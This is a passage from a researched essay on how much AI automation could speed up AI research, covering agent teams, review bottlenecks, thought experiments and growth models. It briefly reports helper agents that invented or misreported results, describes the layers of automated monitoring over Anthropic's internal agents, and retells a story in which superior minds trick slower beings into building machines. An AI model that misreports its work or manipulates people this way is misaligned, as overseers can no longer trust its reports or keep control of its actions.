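Some of the problems also occur in human offices. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reported in January 2026 that when 20 of its agents had to take turns updating a shared file, they did about as much work as two or three would. It got better results after it assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out the plans. None of these results gives us λ, the parallelization exponent, for the thousands of agents that a large AI company can run. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that λ has no single value, because a team that speeds up one task can spoil another.

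### Whether copies think too much alike

Many copies of one model can also waste effort by doing the same work. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described 16 Claude agents writing a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. They worked well together while there were many small faults to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was effectively one huge task, all 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. The extra 15 agents added nothing until Carlini found a way to give each agent different files to work on.

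Splitting up the files solves that problem, but it doesn't help if every copy overlooks the same solution. Trammell imagines that every copy of Claude Fable 5 is as clever as Einstein. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the copies would share biases. He considers this a severe limitation of current AI teams.

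Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one large set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match 33% of the time. Copies of a single model presumably agree even more often.

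Trammell expects the limitation to be temporary. Artificial neural networks are far easier to change than brains, so further training could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size. Copies could also specialise by learning different things. To design a chemical plant, one copy might study reactor chemistry and another industrial control, and they could then work out a plan together. Learning would take time, and longer if it required practice in a real plant, but each copy could save what it learned for later copies.

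Giving copies of a model a different role already helps somewhat, even without further training. The agents that reviewed Bun's code were copies of the model that had written it. They saw only its changes, not its reasoning, and Sumner had told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious errors in code that looked plausible, including one that would have released the same piece of memory twice. In the experiments of Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent noticed every time. Copies can apparently find each other's slips, but it is less clear that they can replace each other's bad ideas, since the same lead agents stuck with theirs for days.

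### When people become the slow part

The port of Bun added slightly over a million lines of code. The software company SmartBear, drawing on a study at Cisco, advises people to review no more than about 500 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read the port once. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on the tests and on checking that the reviewing agents were catching errors. If he had required a person to read every line, the agents would have saved much less time.

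Anthropic also reports that human review became a new bottleneck across the company. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude now also reviews every change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on older changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the faults behind past failures of the company's website.

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied records from over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review took 91% longer. These teams may also have differed from the others in other ways. Writing more code can also slow people down later. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The Cursor projects produced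 far more code at first, but the gain faded within a few months, while their code remained more complicated than before.

People also cause delays between tasks. Suppose an agent works for two hours, and then a person spends an hour checking the result and deciding what to do next. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 3 hours to 1.2, so it becomes only 2.5 times faster. An agent that finishes in the evening may have to wait until morning because the person needs sleep. Sumner avoided much of this delay because his workflows assigned the next task automatically, and his agents kept submitting code at three in the morning. That worked because the tests showed what still needed fixing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the study with Kirgis, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that specifying tasks for AI and supervising it will make up a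 growing part of human jobs.

This may be why Anthropic's research has sped up much less than its coding. In March 2026, the median researcher in a company survey guessed that AI had raised their output about fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

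But the share of work that needs close human attention is falling quickly. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, Claude "leads", which means it does most of the task under supervision after a person gives it a general instruction. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at level 5.

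Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done, and a task that Claude leads may still wait days for a person's approval. Anthropic also compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

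AI may also take over more of the work of deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 moments when researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

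People at Anthropic can already review only some of the work its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

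## Thought experiments and researchers' judgements

No company has yet handed all its AI research to AI systems as good as its best researchers, so nobody can measure how much faster the work would go. Estimates of the speedup come from thought experiments about such a company, or from asking researchers to imagine one.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies that each get a total of 10 million H100-years of computation. One H100-year is the work a single H100 chip does in a year.

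| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | the median at a leading AI company | the usual mix at a company that has hired fast | the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

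NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research. Its AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. To them, the company's 10 million chips seem to run 50 times slower, so Greenblatt and Lifland count them as only 200,000. In SlowCorp, the reverse case, staff work 50 times slower than real people, so their chips seem 50 times faster.

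The 50-fold speed already includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, so AutomatedCorp gains nothing further from researchers who never sleep.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which would mean that SlowCorp's changes make research at least ten times slower. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change in the other direction, so it should make research at least ten times faster, and Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess for this speedup is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster, has to explain the difference.

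A factor of ten already allows for chips being very important. If research needed only thinking, SlowCorp would be 50 times slower because it has less time, and even slower because its staff is smaller and weaker.

The staff grows 5-fold in the first step and 50-fold in the second, but the parallelization exponents that Greenblatt and Lifland assume, 0.7 and 0.3, make the two increases worth about the same:

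5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2.

These exponents are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. If the second exponent were only 0.1, the larger staff would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.2, and AutomatedCorp would still have its 50-fold advantage in speed. One commenter expected a tenfold gain rather than a twentyfold one, partly because a thousand AI research groups might each find the same 20 insights. Greenblatt and Lifland avoid this problem by assuming that the AI researchers think as differently from each other as people do, although today's copies of one model don't.

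They also assume that AI will by then need little computing power to run. Each AI researcher working at 50 times human speed would use about ten chips, so all 200,000 would need about 2 million, a fifth of the chips the company actually has.

### Whether slowing down is the reverse of speeding up

A week may be too short for people to do much research, because they lose time getting started and switching between tasks. Greenblatt and Lifland concede that going from a year to a week probably hurts more than going from a year to 50 years helps. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead.

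The change in ability is also asymmetrical. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mainly raises everyone else to the level of its best. If a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, losing them would hurt SlowCorp more than copying them would help AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland could have balanced this by making AutomatedCorp's best researchers better than any human, but they thought the comparison would be easier to judge if ability stayed within the human range.

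A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* raised the more serious problem that AI companies have adapted to the speed of their staff. SlowCorp couldn't finish a normal training run, since those take longer than a week. If researchers had always been that slow compared with their chips, they would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of the routine tuning. SlowCorp would then still be slower than a real company, but far less helpless. AutomatedCorp would face the opposite mismatch, but would have plenty of time to adapt. The commenter had no intuition about how well an adapted SlowCorp would do.

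Another commenter proposed a version that avoids some of this. All the companies have 200,000 chips for 50 years, but SlowCorp's staff work only one four-hour session a year. That adds up to 200 hours, slightly more than a week of continuous work. Long training runs can finish between sessions, ready for the staff to look at when they return. The commenter thought this SlowCorp would get much more done than the original. This seems the fairer comparison, because only the thinking time changes. The new version also suggests that the original makes slow researchers look worse than they are, and so overstates what fast ones would gain. Greenblatt replied that readers should ignore any effects of chip speed. The commenter agreed in principle but found this hard to do.

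#### Which input is scarce

A company that already has the right balance of staff and chips may gain little from far more of just one. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but extra water hardly helps without more land. They doubt that AI research works this way. The compute available to researchers grew more than 10-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and the added compute remained useful even though the number and speed of researchers grew far less.

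A critic in the comments replied that the scarce input may be the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than total compute. If a company's compute and its largest training runs both grow a thousandfold, it can still run only the same number of large experiments. We can then learn little from the growth since 2012 about what would happen if researchers became much faster while large experiments stayed scarce. The critic doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have produced today's reasoning models, because small models may be too weak for the methods to have any effect.

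The AI researcher Sholto Douglas described the difficulty in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which another commenter quoted. He said researchers test an idea on small models, then on larger ones, and use the trend to predict how it will work on even larger models. But some changes that help small models harm large ones, so a company has to keep training large models to find out which ones do.

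Greenblatt had two replies. First, many methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Researchers first tested the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on models that are tiny by current standards. If small experiments were useless, almost all past progress would be irrelevant to future AI. Second, AutomatedCorp could choose to build a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, a loss that a little over four years of progress in algorithms would offset. A company whose research ran 20 times faster would make that progress in about ten weeks.

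The second reply works if the smaller model is still capable enough for the methods the company wants to test. Neither Greenblatt nor his critic could say how quickly experiments lose value as they get smaller, and the size of the speed-up depends heavily on that rate.

#### The slow aliens

Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry with another thought experiment, about aliens who work 50 times slower than we do, have no researchers better than our median, and own the same chips. To these aliens, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They might wrongly conclude that faster researchers would hardly help because experiments would still limit progress. We could be making the same mistake unless we know of a reason why faster thinking stops helping at about our speed.

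This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from a general rule that research has bottlenecks, since the aliens could cite the same rule. It doesn't work against direct evidence about real companies, such as how long their researchers wait for chips. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments could disprove the symmetry. Comparing their three companies makes it harder to hold two inconsistent intuitions, but someone can fix the inconsistency by lowering the guess about SlowCorp as easily as by raising the one about AutomatedCorp.

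Greenblatt would expect AI research to set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone if the gain were more than about 15 times.

### Yudkowsky on the value of time

AutomatedCorp gets most of its advantage from speed, and Yudkowsky (2013) had already argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that speed is worth more than numbers. He describes time as a resource that lets one event follow another, which he calls "serial causal depth". People in the twenty-first century can do things that people in the eleventh couldn't because inventors built on earlier inventions, and most of those steps had to happen in order.

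He gives the example of Intel, a chip maker that spent about 17% of its sales on research. It could have afforded, at some cost, to double its research staff to try to get new chips twice as fast. It didn't, presumably because later discoveries depended on earlier ones. Carl Shulman pointed out to him that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Yudkowsky has the impression that an extra decade does more for science than a large number of extra scientists. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. The crowd, with advice from several young chess stars, played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions, which he admits substantially weakens the example. He blames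 the poor results of adding scientists mostly on human institutions and slow communication, so he expects one AI to make better use of extra hardware.

Yudkowsky suggests judging whether thinking or equipment limits a field by looking at whether work stops at night. Most laboratories close so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers who didn't need sleep would speed up the work. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their instruments. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, they might get no more done, because they would still have to wait for a telescope. Theoretical mathematicians have almost no equipment to wait for.

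By this test, AI research in 2026 looks more like astronomy than like ordinary laboratory work, because the chips run all night. But the test is unreliable in both directions. A laboratory that closes at night may still be limited by how fast its cells grow, and a company would run expensive chips around the clock even if its researchers were the main limit. Busy equipment shows that machine time is valuable, but better-chosen experiments could still get more out of each hour.

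Yudkowsky concedes that a fast-thinking AI might spend time waiting for sensors and tools, because building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. He compares it to a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, which would use the wait to work out the quickest way to get faster tools. He also doubts that faster hardware would be a main cause of continued AI improvement, because processor speeds had hardly risen since 2004. He expects better algorithms to matter more.

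### What thinking can get out of a few observations

A civilisation in a box would be delayed less if it needed only a few observations. Yudkowsky made that case in 2008 in a short story, *That Alien Message*, in which human geniuses are a thousand times more common than in reality. One day stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit. The message stops after seven weeks, having formed a grid of about four million bits. People spend ten years studying it before the next message arrives.

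The humans suspect from the first grid that it is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. The second grid fits that theory and shows that some of the objects move. From the third they learn how the motion changes, and later grids look much as they predicted. They eventually realise they are being shown a film by slow and rather stupid beings. Once the beings teach them to reply, the humans gain access to the beings' internet, learn their physics, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the beings and half a billion years for the humans.

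Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He suggests that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam would already be considering general relativity after three frames of a falling apple. In theory, each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. At that rate, four million bits would be enough to pick out one theory from an astronomical number, although a picture contains much less information than its number of bits because neighbouring parts are so alike.

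The speeds in the story are far beyond any others in this debate. Fitting half a billion years into three days requires thinking 60 billion times faster than the beings. At 10,000 times human speed, which Yudkowsky and Soares later used as an example of what physics permits, an AI would have the equivalent of about 82 years in three days.

#### Questions the data can't answer

There are also questions that thinking faster cannot answer. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who has three siblings and tells you that the first is male and the second is female. However long you think about this, you won't know the sex of the third. You would need new data, such as family photographs.

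Gravity raises the same problem. Suppose you film an object falling one metre, and you want to know whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre or with the cube. If both laws give the same pull at the starting height, their predictions for the fall differ by about 26 billionths of a metre, which is less than a tenth of the wavelength of visible light. An ordinary camera can't record the difference, so ten years of studying the film wouldn't reveal it. The Moon's orbit easily shows which law is right, because at that distance the pulls they predict differ by a factor of about 60.

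Yudkowsky could reply that he claimed only that the reasoner would have general relativity among its hypotheses, perhaps not as the most likely one. This weaker claim is still useful, because someone who has worked out both laws of gravity knows to look at the Moon next. Fast thinking can therefore reduce the number of observations a researcher needs, but the researcher still needs at least one to tell the remaining theories apart.

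An actual AI would also start with far more than three frames, since it could read most of what people have published. Some of that work contains discoveries nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other, and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He found the connection by reading, but testing it required doctors to treat patients. A small controlled trial partly supported the idea in 1989.

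*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* from If Anyone Builds It accepts that experiments may slow an AI down, but argues that they will do so less than people expect. Engineers who can't tell which of two theories is right can sometimes prepare for both, or build something that works either way. This avoids some experiments, but only when someone has thought of both possibilities.

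In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that if AI could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, machines built molecule by molecule would probably follow soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, and no such machines have followed. This is only a partial test of his view, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and he had in mind an AI that could also design the machines, so he may still be right. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, so it didn't rely on thought alone.

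### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers at least know how they spend their own time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers found ten of them through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the rest through published papers and conference workshops. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

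In sixteen interviews, interviewees mentioned something that could limit or change the path to automated research. Compute came up in 11 and data in five. The question was open, so someone who didn't mention compute may still think it matters. Those who did mention it disagreed about its effect. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could overcome with more hardware, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. One researcher at a leading company thought human time was a major constraint that would disappear once models could judge their own answers.

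Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of the 15 thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had found a similar expectation that AI would take over engineering before it could generate ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 were much better at engineering than at judging ideas, which fits these predictions fairly well.

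Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies said they had watched sceptics' predictions fail. But believers are more likely to join those companies, which also have an incentive to impress investors. Some academics, meanwhile, said their colleagues might think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion. A sample with more academics would probably have given more sceptical answers. Field classified the answers mostly alone, with help from Claude for some categories, so another reader might have counted them differently.

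#### Five guesses about one scenario

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 for a numerical estimate of the speed-up. Field and colleagues didn't ask for one. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks, and thought their views were most typical of people who expect fairly fast progress.

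The researchers had to imagine a company where 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each with that employee's skills and working 30 times as fast. Together, the copies would do 900 times as much thinking. The company would have enough extra chips to run them, but its compute for experiments would grow at the usual rate. The researchers first estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and then estimated the pace of AI progress as a whole. The table shows their answers converted into speed-ups.

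| Researcher | Own past project | 3 to 5 years of AI progress | 10 or more years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2–3× |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | no estimate |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | no estimate | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | no estimate | 3× | 5–10× |

Most of the five researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. Assuming that only the thinking became 30 times faster, Amdahl's formula implies that Researcher 1's project would have spent about 65% of its time waiting on something other than people, and Researcher 4's about 7%. The two researchers may have had different kinds of project in mind.

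The researchers also disagreed about whether the gains would last. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up at first and about a threefold one over a decade. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow. One interviewee thought the easy improvements would run out without more compute. Another expected a new kind of AI design within ten years, which would make exploratory thinking more valuable.

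Only Researcher 3's estimate reached the factor of 20 that Greenblatt and Lifland consider most likely for AutomatedCorp. But AutomatedCorp's AI researchers are faster, more numerous and more able than the copies in Forethought's scenario, and Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate covers only progress in algorithms, whereas Forethought asked about AI progress as a whole.

Nobody has worked in such a company, so these guesses, even averaged, can't measure a speed-up. They are more useful for finding beliefs that are hard to reconcile. Researcher 3 thought that experiments would be at least 2 times faster without bugs, at least another 2 times faster with better design, and 10 times faster at smaller scale, and that better priorities would make the whole project at least 10 times faster. These gains multiply to at least 400, far more than the 8 to 11 that the same researcher called a conservative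 estimate for a whole project. Some of the gains must overlap, since a company with better priorities would skip some of the experiments that the other changes would speed up.

#### How far better thinking could stretch the chips

One of the five said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips. The slow aliens wouldn't have this kind of direct evidence, because SlowCorp, with 625,000 chips per researcher, would hardly need a queue. The queue suggests that real companies are closer than SlowCorp to the point where faster thinking stops helping, but it doesn't show how close.

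The researchers suggested several ways around the queue. The AI copies could watch every experiment and stop failing ones early, or read the entire research literature before choosing what to try. They could also work on things that need few chips, such as better instructions for existing models. One researcher suggested having most of the copies write high-quality text for training the next model.

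The researchers disagreed most about how much smaller experiments would speed up progress. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a gain of 5% to 20%, Researcher 3 expected a factor of 10, and Researcher 4 expected small experiments to speed things up "massively". As in the argument between Greenblatt and his critic, the answer depends on how well results from small experiments predict results from large ones. One interviewee pointed out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

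Since these interviews, Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal benchmark has measured something close to one of the quantities the researchers guessed, the gain from better-designed experiments. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a saving of only 10% to 15%, while Researchers 3 and 4 expected the experimental work to go 2 to 5 times faster. Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 is closer to the higher guesses, but it is uncertain enough that the lower ones could still be right. TasteVal's experiments are small, and the researchers expected the worst delays in large ones.

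## Growth models of automated research

The researchers who guessed at a speed-up imagined a company with a fixed number of AI copies. If those copies improved AI, the company could soon run more or better copies, and progress would speed up again. Economists use growth models to study how each new idea affects the search for the next one, and some now apply these models to AI research.

Most of the models cover only software, and test whether better algorithms, data and training methods could keep AI progress accelerating while a company's chips stay the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that sceptics often point to the limits of hardware. New chips do depend on factories and power supplies that take years to build, but better software can run on the chips a company already has.

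### When progress feeds on itself

Chan and colleagues start from the equation that economists use to estimate λ, the parallelization exponent, for human research:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, c is a constant, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If E is proportional to A, the equation becomes

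growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

with a different constant. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Economists express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research labour than the next improvement requires, so growth speeds up. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it fades.

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately. For the American economy, the figures Bloom and colleagues use give 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27, far below 1.

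AI research looks more favourable. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software has recently needed to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings take

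4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

According to the same equation, all later doublings would happen within the next two months, and software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect this to happen, because r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The estimate of 17 months for a tenfold acceleration therefore assumes that r stays the same and nothing else slows progress.

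The date also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. Since a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high, 17 months may be too short even if the estimates of r are right.

### How uncertain r is

The estimates of r are imprecise. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

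Much of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate of AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same result. The estimates range from a factor of 1.5 a year for training small models to a factor of 10 for all methods of improving a model. If research effort triples each year, as the paper assumes, these figures imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1.

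Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly while software improved, so some of the apparent benefit of new ideas may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. If bigger computers did contribute, r would be lower for a company whose chips stay the same. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them could raise r.

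Another problem is that the estimates measure how efficiently developers train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a company can run the model. Counting published authors as research labour also misses people in neighbouring fields.

Even if r is above 1, the acceleration could take a long time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose a spread of values for r to match the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. In 74% of cases, r was above 1. In these, the median time until software quality became infinite was 17 months, but 15% took more than five years because progress accelerates very slowly when r is barely above 1. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

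### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Chan and colleagues' calculation is about research without people, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI, as companies use it now, would keep accelerating progress if those companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

In one calculation, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both tripled each year. Tripling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 7 points. If a company stopped adding staff and chips, that 7-point gain would have to triple its research effort to maintain the pace of progress. Each point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%, and progress would accelerate only if the increase were larger.

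So far, the gain in output per point has probably been below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had raised their output fourfold, the gain was about 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

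Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. Research effort also includes compute, so it rises by less than staff output does. Anthropic's staff have since informally reported a twelvefold gain, but the same doubts apply to it, and the company's newer models presumably score more points, so it may not pass the test either. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They add that it seems to be getting stronger, and an average since early 2025 could hide a larger recent gain.

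In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also reports OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's coding tests.

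These records are good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about r, which matters once AI can. Naam thinks diminishing returns would probably stop even fully autonomous AI from causing an explosion, but his estimate of 5 to 10 depends on current data, and he accepts that it could change. Cunningham and colleagues' gap, 9% against 15%, is less than a factor of 2. The difference between the two estimates suggests how little anyone can conclude from public data.

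Both assessments came out before METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also on Noahpinion, quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. METR's report weakens one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing faster than its models' capabilities.

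A doubling of speed doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more staff and chips, because Anthropic has been adding both. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose two programs each use half of a company's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that program needed no compute, the company's total compute use would only halve. Some programs also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient.

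### Tasks that people still do

The equation for r assumes that AI has taken over all research tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period when people still do some of them. He objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because that implies enough beginners could replace any expert. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and the same may be true of copies of a weak AI.

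Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, and L human researchers do the rest. If AI labour is unlimited, the most research they can produce together is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is between 0 and 1, so every task matters to some degree. The table shows the limit as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

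| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

Suppose AI has automated 90% of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human effort. If σ, which measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another, is near 0, extra AI work elsewhere can't make up for the shortage of human work, and total research output rises only tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, AI work can partly make up for the shortage, and the limit is 100-fold. For example, a researcher with good judgement might choose the best three of a hundred experiments, but a company with enough AI labour and computing power could run thirty and rely less on that judgement.

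Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 in his own calculations. In the table, the limit at 99% automation is over a thousand times higher with that value than with σ near 0.

AI labour is limited, however. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves fast enough in both the range of tasks it can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and the amount of work it does per chip, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

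His model has a measure like r for both efficiency and capability. The efficiency measure is essentially the same r that Chan and colleagues use, and he estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. He estimates the capability measure at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases the capability estimate on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, which have doubled in length every four to seven months, and on an assumption about how many research tasks take people a long time.

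When Tadepalli drew values at random from these ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. This happened in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI never takes over every task in this model, so an explosion doesn't require complete automation, only that the human share shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute they need for experiments and for training new models. Including it could only make an intelligence explosion harder to achieve, so the 49% isn't the probability of one. His more useful finding is that the tasks people still do may be a weaker limit than the number of AI researchers a fixed supply of chips can run. Efficiency was the lower of the two measures in 80% of cases.

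### Whether more thinking can replace more compute

Suppose a company has far more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute is above 1, more thinking can replace experiments well enough for research to keep speeding up. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips sets a maximum on research effort, however many AI researchers the company runs.

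Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

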